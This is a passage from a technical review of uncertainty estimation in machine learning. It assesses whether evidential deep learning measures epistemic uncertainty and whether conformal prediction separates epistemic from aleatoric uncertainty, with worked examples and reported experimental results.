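| Squared-error loss | 92.9 | 89.7 |
| Posterior network | 91.8 | 89.2 |
| Prior network | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| Natural posterior network | 20.0 | 86.2 |
| Distilled dropout | 87.8 | 89.4 |
| Distilled ensemble | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Distilled bootstrap | 94.9 | 90.3 |

Belief matching detects unfamiliar images almost as well as the best distilled network, even though its epistemic estimate barely changes with sample size. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that a network's epistemic estimate measures ignorance.

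The natural posterior network's score of 20 per cent means that familiar images usually had higher mutual information than unfamiliar ones. When Shen and colleagues used differential entropy, another standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, from the same network, the score rose to 63 per cent, which means that unfamiliar images ranked higher more often than not.

Adding outlier training or a density estimate did not reliably help. The prior network trained on outliers from a similar photograph collection, yet it detected unfamiliar images less well than belief matching, which used no outliers. The prior network's results improved without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals. When Shen and colleagues inspected a posterior network with a two-dimensional encoding, they found that the density estimate behaved as intended, but the encoder had placed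 unfamiliar images among the familiar ones.

Error ranking corresponds to selective classification, in which a system declines the cases it is most likely to get wrong. The methods score similarly on this task. On CIFAR-10, the distilled bootstrap scored 90.3 per cent and an evidential variant based on Fisher information scored 90.4. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same variant led by 85.8 to 83.2, although Shen and colleagues describe distillation as having a clear advantage. The task also uses total uncertainty, so success does not depend on how that total is split into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

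### Evidence as an energy score

Shen and colleagues explain the good detection results by comparing evidential training with an older technique for detecting unfamiliar inputs. That technique keeps the sum of a classifier's exponentiated logits, which softmax discards, and defines an input's energy as the negative logarithm of that sum. Its training lowers the energy of familiar inputs and raises the energy of chosen outliers, while a separate loss term keeps the class probabilities accurate.

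Evidential training does almost the same thing with S, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. It pushes S towards about 1/λ on training inputs. If training includes outliers, it pushes S on them down to K, the value of S with no evidence. The energy is then −log S, and λ sets its level for familiar inputs. A small λ puts the levels for familiar inputs and outliers far apart, which may be why a small λ helps detection.

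Shen and colleagues tested whether the Dirichlet theory contributed anything more by replacing the loss with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's parameters and the target's. The networks detected unfamiliar and ambiguous images about as well as before.

An energy score carries some information about ignorance, since epistemic uncertainty is usually higher for inputs unlike the training data. But the score has no natural scale, and the training loss does not make it distinguish a case with ten relevant examples from a case with ten thousand. Without outliers or a density estimate, training does not even ensure that the score separates inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't. On the synthetic problem, belief matching could not separate regions with data from regions without it.

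### Can labels teach a network how ignorant it is?

Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman began the theoretical criticism in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022). They required that the epistemic uncertainty of a second-order distribution fall steadily as the sample grows, and that the distribution shrink to a single point as the sample becomes infinite. They analysed the loss of posterior networks, which combines a term for fitting the labels with a reward for entropy, weighted by λ. They argued that minimising this loss violates the first requirement if λ is zero or too small, and the second if λ is too large.

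Shen and colleagues found that two of the three proofs wrongly took the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be 0, when it is minus infinity. Because the loss rewards entropy, such a distribution incurs an infinite penalty for any positive λ, so the ideal distribution never shrinks to a point. The claim about values of λ that are too small therefore no longer holds, and the claim about large values becomes stronger.

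In a second paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman asked whether a better loss could solve the problem. For ordinary probabilities, a proper scoring rule is a loss for which the best strategy is to report the true probabilities. They argued that virtually no such rule exists for second-order distributions.

Suppose one machine produces fair coins, and another produces two-headed and two-tailed coins in equal numbers. If we toss each coin once, both machines give heads half the time. A loss computed from one toss per coin therefore has the same average for either machine, so it cannot reward the correct second-order distribution in both cases.

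Shen and colleagues reply that this result applies to losses computed from labels. If a developer can construct a sensible second-order distribution by other means, a network can learn to match it directly. Distillation could therefore still work, but the reply does not defend ordinary evidential training, whose target comes from λ.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) define a reference distribution that could be a sensible target for the evidential estimate. If many fresh training sets of size N were drawn from the same source and an ordinary network were trained on each, the reference distribution would be the distribution of those networks' predictions for one input.

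For a fair coin tossed N times, the estimated chance of heads has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 0.05 for 100 tosses and 0.005 for 10,000. An evidential network with λ = 0.01 would ideally output the Dirichlet (51, 51), whose standard deviation of 0.049 is about right for 100 tosses but ten times too wide for 10,000.

Jürgens and colleagues prove that losses which score only the average prediction, including those used in regression, do not determine a unique second-order distribution Q. Without a penalty, losses that average the score over Q, as most classification losses do, collapse Q to a point. With a penalty of weight λ, some values of λ always give a distribution different from the reference. Shen and colleagues give an explicit formula for how the ideal distribution depends on λ.

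The reference distribution is also a choice, which Jürgens and colleagues call pragmatic. It measures how much predictions would vary with another training sample from the same source. If every such sample led to the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar disease, the distribution would be narrow despite the ignorance. Young found a similar collapse in ensembles.

### Distillation passes the test

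A distilled network imitates a collection of ordinary networks, so its target depends on the data. If those networks agree more as data accumulate, the Dirichlet narrows.

Earlier versions took predictions from an ensemble or from dropout. Shen and colleagues added a version based on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They trained 100 networks, each on a random subset containing 80 per cent of the training data. The distilled network's epistemic estimate fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew, so it passed the sample-size test.

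Passing shows only that the estimate moves in the right direction; its size may still be wrong. The subsets overlap heavily, so their results vary less than results from fresh samples would. For a simple average, such as the share of heads, subsets containing 80 per cent of the data give half the standard deviation of the reference distribution. Neural networks add variation from their random starting weights, which makes the size of the estimate harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues leave a full theoretical analysis to future work.

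Shen and colleagues found that detection improved as they increased the number of bootstrap networks from 5 to 100, especially when the familiar data were CIFAR-100, but each added network has to be trained. The distilled network also inherits the faults of the networks it imitates. If their predictions agree on a case for which they had no relevant training data, the distilled network will learn a small epistemic estimate for that case.

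### Newer derivations leave the scale of evidence arbitrary

Several papers from 2026 keep evidential training on labels but give it a new justification. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interprets evidence as counts in a modified form of Bayes' rule, in which each label counts as τ observations instead of one, where τ = 1/λ. The paper shows that mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2S) when S is large. For the Dirichlet (51, 51), this gives 1/204, or about 0.005 nats, as in the table above.

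The derivation shows that vacuity and mutual information both shrink in proportion to 1/S, but it does not make S grow with the sample size. Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty does not reach zero even with unlimited data, so their method fails the sample-size test. They call the quantity distributional uncertainty and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights. That description is more accurate, but users still cannot tell from the quantity whether more data would help.

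Another weakness is that the penalty used by Sensoy and colleagues does not limit evidence for the true class, so a network can lower its loss by producing ever larger outputs. In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) penalise evidence for every class. They also calculate evidence from the angle between an input's encoding and a learned prototype of each class, so the length of the encoding has no effect and the evidence for a class cannot exceed a learned maximum.

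These changes improve the detection of unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the detection score rose from 80.4 per cent for the original method to 93.6 per cent. But the loss combines squared error with a penalty on all evidence, and the theorem of Shen and colleagues covers losses of this form. Its target does not depend on sample size, so it fails the test in principle. Tang and colleagues chose the penalty weight on validation data, using 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for images of blood cells, so the scale of the evidence comes from tuning. They also prove a bound that tightens as the sample grows, but it applies to prediction error, not the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate.

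Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, instead simplify the loss by calculating it once, at the Dirichlet's mean, rather than averaging it over the whole Dirichlet. They prove that, for smooth losses, the difference between the two versions shrinks in proportion to 1/(S + 1), so it is small when evidence is plentiful. An ordinary softmax classifier is a special case of this approach.

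The simplified loss depends only on the Dirichlet mean, which stays the same when every parameter is doubled. The labels therefore determine the class probabilities but not the total evidence, which depends on the penalty or on incidental details of training. As a result, the method has no mechanism for passing the sample-size test.

### Training directly on counts

If labels cannot determine what evidence means, a developer can define it separately. Wang (2026) tried this in *Decoupling Is Not Identification* with a small language model that predicts the next character of *Moby-Dick*. Wang could count exactly how often each eight-character sequence occurred in the training text. The model output its probabilities and total evidence separately, so it could in principle combine a confident prediction with little evidence.

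The standard evidential design restricts that combination. Because every α_k is at least 1, no class can have a probability above 1 − (K − 1)/S. With 48 possible characters, a probability of 99 per cent requires S to be at least 4,700. If a sequence appeared only once in training but the model can complete it from general patterns in English, the model cannot output both a low S to reflect the single example and a high probability for the next character.

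Even with separate outputs, standard evidential training left almost no correlation between evidence and the true count (0.001, after controlling for the model's confidence). Wang then trained the evidence output on the counts themselves, withholding the counts of 20 per cent of the sequences. On the withheld sequences, the correlation was 0.201. The model gave more evidence to the common sequence than to the rare one in 82 per cent of pairs matched for prediction and confidence.

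This is a sample-size test across cases within one training set. A model with standard training fails it, and one trained on counts partly passes. The count-trained model often ranks cases correctly, but its amounts are inaccurate. Over all withheld sequences, a constant guess predicted the logarithm of the count more accurately than the model did. When Wang gave common and rare counts equal weight, the model was more accurate than the constant guess.

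Even a better count would not necessarily identify likely mistakes. Wang ranked the model's predictions from most to least certain and averaged the error rate over increasingly large shares of them, starting with the most certain. Ranking by entropy gave 0.283, while ranking by vacuity gave 0.515, which is about the model's overall error rate and so no better than a random order. More than half of the errors came on sequences that the model had seen in training. In this text, a sequence's rarity was a poor guide to how hard it was to predict, though the experiment used one novel and a very small model.

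### Evidence as a useful ranking

The remaining defence is that evidence can be useful even if it doesn't measure ignorance or pass the sample-size test. Meinert and colleagues call evidential regression a heuristic with decent results in practice, and Shen and colleagues still regard evidential networks as efficient detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues note that detection and similar tasks need only relative values, so the less familiar of two inputs only has to get the higher uncertainty score.

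Evidence has to give a better ranking than simpler scores, and the results of Hayta and colleagues are discouraging. They trained classifiers to recognise 30 spoken commands, then set a threshold so that 99.9 per cent of the answers given were correct. An ordinary softmax classifier that ranked recordings by entropy answered 88.4 per cent of all recordings correctly. A standard evidential classifier answered 81.6 per cent correctly, whether it used entropy or vacuity. Results varied considerably between runs, and all the recordings came from the familiar dataset, where vacuity is less useful.

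When Hayta and colleagues added the penalty to the softmax classifier, the ranking by vacuity improved, and the share answered correctly under vacuity rose from 62.0 to 80.4 per cent. They see practical value in evidential methods, but vacuity never clearly beat the best entropy scores in this experiment.

The ranking can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. When Tang and colleagues trained the original evidential method on images of blood cells, its average detection score on three other kinds of medical image was 29.9 per cent, so it usually ranked the unfamiliar images as more certain than the blood cells. They suggest that these images produced unusually large internal signals, which the network converted into evidence. Their own method scored 75.3 per cent. Developers who use evidence to rank inputs therefore have to test it on the kinds of unfamiliar input their system is likely to receive.

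## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and can it tell the two apart?

Conformal prediction guarantees that its prediction sets contain the true value at a chosen rate, on average over all cases. It cannot tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because it sizes the sets from past errors, and a two-metre error counts the same whether noise or a poor model caused it. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) calls the method, in a sense, orthogonal to most others. An evidential network gives an answer and attaches a degree of uncertainty to it, whereas conformal prediction fixes the confidence level in advance and makes the answer as wide as that level requires.

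### The algorithm

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. The version in common use, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. The user chooses an error rate δ, such as 0.1 for 90 per cent coverage, and a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is larger the worse a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x. The steps, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give them, are:

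1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Compute the score of each of the n labelled cases in the calibration set, which played no part in training.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is at most q.

For a numerical outcome, the simplest score is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the prediction. Suppose a network estimates distances from photographs, the calibration set has 19 cases, and δ is 0.1. Then (n + 1)(1 − δ) is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest of the 19 errors. If the two largest errors are 0.8 and 1.3 metres, q is 0.8 metres. When the network predicts 5 metres for a new photograph, the interval runs from 4.2 to 5.8 metres.

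With only eight calibration cases, q would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores. By convention q is then infinite, so the interval contains every possible distance. An informative 90 per cent interval therefore needs at least nine calibration cases.

### Why the guarantee holds for any model

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition, but it may fail if a hospital replaces its scanner after calibration.

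The true answer for the new case also has a score, still unknown, which brings the total to 20 with the 19 calibration scores. Training fixed the score function before any of these cases came in, so shuffling the cases only shuffles their scores. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the truth exactly when that rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90 per cent. For other values of n and δ, rounding can push coverage above 1 − δ, but by no more than 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties.

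This argument holds however good or bad the model is. A network that answers "5 metres" to every photograph also gets 90 per cent coverage, but its intervals are much wider because its errors are larger. The calibration cases have to be separate from the training data, because a network usually makes smaller errors on examples it was trained on, and a threshold computed from those errors would be too low.

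The 90 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the long-run coverage from one calibration set of 19 follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its mean is 90 per cent and its standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points. About one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80 per cent. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points.

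### Marginal and conditional coverage

This guarantee is for marginal coverage, the share of all cases whose prediction set contains the true value. Conditional coverage is that share within one kind of case, which can be much lower.

Suppose half of the photographs are clear and half are foggy. The network's errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in clear weather and 3 metres in fog. With a large calibration set, the 90 per cent threshold for the pooled errors is about 3.85 metres. An interval of ±3.85 metres contains the true value for almost every clear photograph but for only 80 per cent of the foggy ones. The average coverage is 90 per cent, so the guarantee holds, but the intervals miss the true value for 20 per cent of foggy photographs, twice the rate the user asked for.

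If the developer knows the relevant groups in advance, calibrating separately on clear and foggy photographs gives 90 per cent coverage in each group. Without assumptions about the distribution, exact coverage cannot be guaranteed for every individual input. When features vary continuously, no two inputs are exactly alike, so we never observe how outcomes vary at one precise input. Any method that promised such coverage for all distributions would then have to return trivial sets, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from this known impossibility result and looks for weaker guarantees that are still useful.

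### Intervals that vary in width

A better score can still bring conditional coverage closer to the target. The scaled residual divides each error by an estimate σ̂(x) of the noise level at that input:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ̂(x)

interval = f(x) ± q σ̂(x)

If σ̂(x) is correct in the fog example, the scaled errors have the same distribution in both kinds of weather, and q is about 1.64.

| Photographs | Plain interval | Plain coverage | Scaled interval | Scaled coverage |
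|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | ±3.85 m | over 99.9% | ±1.64 m | 90% |
| Foggy | ±3.85 m | 80% | ±4.93 m | 90% |

Conformalised quantile regression starts from a range instead of a single prediction. For δ = 0.1, a model estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome for each input. The score is the distance from y to the nearer end of this range, counted as negative when y lies inside. Conformal calibration then moves both ends outwards by q, or inwards if q is negative. If the estimated range is 3 to 9 metres and q is 0.5, the interval runs from 2.5 to 9.5 metres. The interval can be asymmetric around the most likely value, which helps when large errors mostly fall on one side. However, q is the same for every input.

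The marginal guarantee holds for any score, so a bad estimate of the noise or the percentiles does not break it, but it can break conditional coverage. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) warns that standard conformal intervals can be misleadingly narrow where there is little or no training data. There, the noise estimate σ̂(x) is also an extrapolation and may be low where the prediction is worst.

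*Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (Duma, Lamminpää and colleagues, 2025) adapts the threshold more directly. Its models compress many measurements, such as the wavelengths in an airborne image, into a few summary variables. The method computes error thresholds for separate ranges of each summary variable and combines them for a new case. The intervals therefore vary with the input, but the exact coverage guarantee applies only to the version with one threshold.

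### One threshold for noise and model error

In the fog example, the network's predictions were right on average and only the noise varied. Real errors also contain mistakes by the model. Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, write the absolute residual as

|y − f(x)| = |ε + m(x)|

where ε is the noise and m(x) is the model error, the difference between the true average outcome at x and the prediction. The noise is aleatoric and the model error is epistemic. Split conformal prediction pools these residuals over all inputs and takes one threshold from the pool. Both parts affect the threshold, but nothing in it shows how much each contributed.

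Two hypothetical networks can get the same conformal intervals even though one's errors come from noise and the other's from poor predictions. Network A always predicts the true average distance, but noise puts each measured distance 2 metres above or below it with equal odds. Network B has noise-free measurements, but its predictions are 2 metres too high for half of the scenes and 2 metres too low for the rest. Every absolute residual is 2 metres in both cases, so both networks get intervals of ±2 metres. Better training could shrink only B's interval, potentially to zero. The signs of the errors do not distinguish the networks either, since half are positive in each case. To tell them apart, someone would have to measure the same scene repeatedly and check whether the measured distance changes, as it would for A but not for B.

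*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also concludes that the nonconformity score adds the two kinds of uncertainty together and that there is no sensible way to separate them without further information. In its example, a model is given only one of the two features that determine the average outcome. The effect of the missing feature is epistemic and the remaining variation is aleatoric, but the residuals contain only their sum.

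Sale and colleagues ask when the width is right for each input. If the model error is constant and the noise has the same distribution at every input, the residuals do too. One threshold then gives the chosen coverage at every input, and the width correctly reflects the combined uncertainty. It still does not separate the epistemic part from the aleatoric part, as networks A and B show.

If the noise varies while the model error stays constant, a plain interval is too wide in quiet regions and too narrow in noisy ones. Sale and colleagues recommend dividing the residuals by the noise level σ(x), and argue that the scaled residuals then look the same everywhere. This is exactly true only if the model error is zero. The scaled residual is |z + m/σ(x)|, where m is the model error and z is the noise in standard deviations, so a fixed error matters more where the noise is low. For example, if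 the model error is 1 metre and the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in half of the cases and 4 metres in the other half, scaling by the true noise level gives about 85 per cent coverage in the quiet half and 95 per cent in the noisy half.

If both noise and model error vary, the interval also has to widen where the model is likely to be wrong, but an estimate of noise alone doesn't show where that is. Sale and colleagues point to scores that add this information, for example by measuring disagreement among the models in an ensemble. A developer could instead fit σ̂(x) to the sizes of errors on held-out cases. The intervals would then widen for either reason, and the user would again not know which one applied.

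### Classification: two labels, two possible reasons

For a classifier, a common score is one minus the probability the model gives a label. If the threshold is 0.7, the prediction set contains every label with at least a 30 per cent probability. The blurred scan and the scan of an unknown disease both had a 50 per cent probability of disease, so both get the set {diseased, healthy}, one because it is ambiguous and the other because it is unfamiliar.

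Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* that a single predicted distribution does not show how far it is from the true one. A different score computed from the same probabilities would therefore not separate the scans.

In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on synthetic data. They moved clusters of points from different classes closer together and tracked the uncertainty at the midpoint between them. Epistemic uncertainty fell because more data lay near the midpoint, and aleatoric uncertainty rose because the classes overlapped more. The classifier gave the classes equal probabilities at the midpoint throughout, so the entropy of its prediction did not change.

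An unfamiliar case does not always produce a large set. If the classifier gives a case of the unknown disease a 97 per cent probability of being healthy, the set is {healthy}. The chosen error rate, δ, also matters. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) used the set sizes of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to detect pictures of clothes, which the classifier had never seen. With δ = 0.01, an unfamiliar image ranked as more uncertain than a familiar one 95.4 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 94.8 per cent for the entropy of the raw probabilities. With δ = 0.05 the figure was 55.1 per cent, and with δ = 0.1 it was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The researchers had added the most likely label to every empty set. At δ = 0.1 practically all sets then had the same size, so size could not be used to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

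### Does conformal prediction capture only aleatoric uncertainty?

Many papers state that conformal prediction captures only, or mostly, aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* makes this claim about standard scores. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) and *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2026) make it about conformal prediction in general. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) argues that this is because the score uses softmax probabilities, which cannot express epistemic uncertainty. It also acknowledges that nobody has formalised the link between set size and aleatoric uncertainty.

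The best theoretical support comes from an ideal case in which the true label probabilities are known. The smallest set with the required coverage then depends only on those probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) reports that the entropy of the labels given the input bounds the average size of this ideal set. But knowing the true probabilities means there is no model error, so the ideal case excludes epistemic uncertainty.

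Real prediction sets also reflect epistemic uncertainty. Network B faced no noise, so the whole width of its interval was epistemic. More generally, if a developer replaces a good model with a poor one on the same data, the noise stays the same but the residuals grow, and the intervals usually widen. The claim that conformal prediction captures only aleatoric uncertainty is therefore false if it is about what determines the size of the sets.

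Standard conformal scores do not reliably make the prediction set larger for the cases the model is ignorant about. Suppose a model's predictions are correct on average for 95 per cent of cases, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 metre. The other 5 per cent are unfamiliar, and for these the predictions have the same noise but are also off by 10 metres. Including the unfamiliar cases widens every 90 per cent interval slightly, from 1.64 to 1.94 metres either side of the prediction. Coverage is then 94.7 per cent for familiar cases and practically zero for unfamiliar ones.

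Chau and colleagues add a third factor, the limited size of the calibration set. To compute a label's conformal p-value, they add its score to the calibration scores and take the share of all these scores that are at least as large as the label's. One of their measures of ambiguity is the second-largest p-value. With n calibration cases, it is at least 1/(n + 1), or 0.05 when n is 19, even if the classifier is perfect. With a perfect classifier and unlimited calibration data, it is zero when labels are certain and, in their study, stays positive when labels vary. They therefore call such measures total conformal uncertainty and do not divide them into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

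### Changes in set size

A change in a prediction set's size after a known intervention can help explain why the set was large, which can't be determined from a single set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) studies how much the sets shrink when the model receives more information. It proves that the reduction lies between two generalised measures of information, up to terms for model error and finite calibration data. If a second scan reduces {diseased, healthy} to {healthy} for most patients, much of the uncertainty was reducible by scanning again. The hospital has to collect second scans from some patients to find this out.

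*ConformaDecompose* (2026) changes the calibration instead. It starts from an interval based on the whole calibration set, recalibrates on cases similar to the new one, and treats the width this removes as epistemic uncertainty caused by calibration. The remaining width is not purely aleatoric, because the nearby residuals still contain model error. For example, all of Network B's uncertainty is epistemic, but its interval would stay at ±2 metres however local the calibration.

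Retraining the model gives more direct evidence. Full conformal prediction, the older and slower form of the method, needs no separate calibration set. For each candidate label, it adds the new case to the data with that label, retrains the model, and checks whether the label's score is in line with the others. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the resulting sets with split conformal sets and found two opposing effects. Training on more data improves the model and shrinks the sets, but training on the candidate label makes the model favour that label, which enlarges them. The second effect is strongest where the model has little data.

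They call the strength of this pull formability. If p is a label's probability before the model trains on the new case with that label, and p′ is its probability afterwards, then for exact Bayesian updating

variance of the label's probability under Q = p × (p′ − p)

The formula gives the correct variance for the coin from earlier. Under a uniform belief about its bias, the probability of heads is 1/2, and it rises by 1/6 to 2/3 after one observed head. The product is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, which is the variance of a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. For a coin known to be fair, observing a head doesn't change the probability of heads, so the variance is zero.

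The difference in size between full and split sets is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it records only whether a label enters or leaves the set, not how much its probability changes. The estimate p × (p′ − p) avoids this problem, and in many of the researchers' tests it detected errors about as well as the best existing methods. But it requires a new round of training for every candidate label of every new case, whereas evidential networks were attractive because they need only a single pass.

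## How have evidential networks and conformal prediction been combined?

Researchers have used an evidential network's output to compute the nonconformity score, to set an interval's width before conformal calibration, and to provide a separate warning beside the finished prediction set. The coverage guarantee holds for any score, so adding evidence does not invalidate it. But the epistemic estimate affects the sets much less than the papers suggest. None of five published systems enlarges the set when the epistemic estimate rises while the predicted distribution of outcomes stays the same.

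### A score in which vacuity cancels out

Karimi and Samavi (2024), in *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, designed a nonconformity score to carry epistemic uncertainty into the prediction set. They set a classifier's negative logits to zero, treat the result as evidence, and calculate the mean probabilities p_k and the vacuity u = K/S as usual. They then calculate three quantities for each label k:

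surprisal = (u / K) × (−log p_k) / p_k

utility = φ_k × p_k

rank factor = K / (K − j_k)

Here φ_k is the label's ordinary softmax probability, and j_k is the number of labels with a higher mean probability. The surprisal gives every label an equal share of the vacuity and magnifies it for improbable labels. The cost C_k of a label is its rank factor times its surprisal, divided by its utility, which simplifies to

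C_k = u × (−log p_k) / (φ_k × p_k² × (K − j_k))

score of label k = C_k / (the largest cost of any label for the same image)

Vacuity, u, multiplies every label's cost by the same factor, so it cancels when the score divides one cost by another and has no effect on the scores or the prediction sets. Karimi and Samavi describe u as a coefficient that adapts the score to the input, particularly far from the training data, but it adapts only the costs.

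The earlier three-class outputs with evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (30, 30, 30) both have mean and softmax probabilities of 1/3 for every class if the logits within each output are equal. With ties broken in a fixed order, the three scores are 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for both outputs, so complete ignorance and strong conflicting evidence produce the same prediction set.

Evidence can still affect the prediction set through the mean probabilities. When total evidence is low, the 1 in α_k = e_k + 1 pulls every probability towards 1/K. But conflicting evidence also flattens the probabilities, so the score cannot be used to distinguish low evidence from conflicting evidence.

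Removing the division would have kept vacuity in the score, but it would not have solved the problem. Higher vacuity would raise every label's score, and only labels with scores at or below the threshold enter the set, so images with less evidence would tend to get smaller sets.

The experiments also reveal little about evidential training, because Karimi and Samavi used nine ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Ordinary training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, so evidence calculated from them has no fixed meaning.

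Karimi and Samavi tested the score on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 15,000 images for calibration. They compared it with two established methods, adaptive prediction sets (APS) and regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS). APS adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. RAPS also penalises unlikely labels to keep the sets small. At 90 per cent coverage with the network ResNet-152, the evidential score gave an average of 1.75 labels per set, compared with 2.67 for RAPS and 10.36 for APS. It also gave the smallest sets on the other eight networks.

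An appendix adds a simpler method, least ambiguous sets, whose score is one minus the softmax probability. The next table compares all four methods on ResNet-152, leaving out empty sets. To calculate the coverage gap, Karimi and Samavi grouped images by set size and took the largest difference between any group's coverage and 90 per cent. They tuned RAPS to minimise this gap, which made its sets larger.

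| Method | Mean set size | Largest coverage gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| APS | 10.85 | 7.2 |
| RAPS, tuned for even coverage | 3.93 | 2.5 |
| Least ambiguous sets | 1.75 | 14.1 |
| Evidential score | 1.76 | 7.7 |

The evidential score's size advantage disappears against least ambiguous sets, which use no evidence. Across all nine networks, the two methods' average set sizes differ by at most 0.09 labels. The evidential score still gives more even coverage, with about half the coverage gap on ResNet-152. Because vacuity cancels, this improvement must come from how the formula reshapes the classifier's probabilities.

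The small evidential sets also fail on the images that the classifier gets most wrong. When the classifier ranked the true label first, the sets contained 1.47 labels on average and almost always included the true one. The average size rose to 2.84 labels when the true label ranked fourth to sixth, but fell to 2.00 when it ranked below the hundredth place, and none of the sets in this last group contained it. No method with small sets could cover such images, but set size was also a poor indicator of how wrong the classifier was.

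### Empty sets as a way of declining

Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, in *An Uncertainty Quantification Method Based on Evidence theory and Conformal Prediction*, use a network with an evidential output and a much simpler score, 1 − p_k, where p_k is the mean probability of label k. A label enters the prediction set if p_k is at least 1 − q, where q is the conformal threshold. If no label reaches that level, the set is empty, which they interpret as "I don't know".

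With no evidence, every label has a mean probability of 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and a score of 1 − 1/K. The prediction set is empty if the threshold q is below that score and contains every label otherwise.

In the experiments, unfamiliar inputs led to either more empty prediction sets or larger sets. With a 99 per cent coverage target, a LeNet network trained on ten classes of handwritten digits gave empty sets for 0.23 per cent of ordinary test images, 23.76 per cent of pictures of clothes and 27.83 per cent of digits with heavy added noise. A network trained on records of Titanic passengers to predict one of two outcomes gave sets averaging 1.50 labels for ordinary passengers and 1.73 for unrelated records of forest fires.

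Only a minority of the unfamiliar images produced empty sets. LeNet still gave exactly one digit for 69 per cent of the clothes and 72 per cent of the noisy digits. Hoblos and colleagues report coverage of only 10.48 per cent on the noisy digits, so most of those single answers were wrong.

An empty set also doesn't show whether the network had no evidence or strong evidence spread evenly over all ten digits, because both give the same mean probabilities and therefore the same set. The comparisons don't isolate the benefit of evidence either, because the only other conformal method in the study was built on logistic regression, a simpler classifier. Its sets contained 2.5 digits on average, compared with 1 for the evidential network. An ordinary LeNet with the same score would have been a fairer baseline.

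The results for a second network, ConvNet, are inconsistent. Hoblos and colleagues report that its sets covered 88.58 per cent of ordinary digits, far below the 99 per cent target. With 12,000 calibration images, the shortfall is too large to be due to chance. They also report that 78.95 per cent of the sets contained one digit, and the average size of 0.79 implies that almost all the others were empty. An empty set cannot contain the correct digit, so coverage could not have been much above 79 per cent.

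### Vacuity in the score and beside the set

A newer system puts vacuity in the score without dividing it out. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, considers classifiers that combine several types of input, such as text, sound and video, when some of them may be missing. The network produces separate evidence from each input and further evidence from a combined representation. For two sources a and b, the combined evidence for class k is

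e_k = e_k(a) × e_k(b) / K + e_k(a) + e_k(b)

A missing input supplies no evidence, so it leaves the other source's evidence unchanged. When both sources support the same class, the product adds evidence beyond their sum. With ten classes, evidence of 10 and 5 for the same class combines to give 20 rather than 15.

The nonconformity score is

score of label k = 1 − p_k + w × vacuity

where the developer chooses the weight w on validation data. The last term is the same for every label, so higher vacuity makes it harder for any label to enter the set. Suppose that w is 0.5, the threshold is 0.9, and three labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If vacuity is 0.1, a label needs a probability of at least 0.15, so the set contains all three. If vacuity is 0.5, a label needs at least 0.35, so only the first remains. More ignorance has reduced the set from three labels to one.

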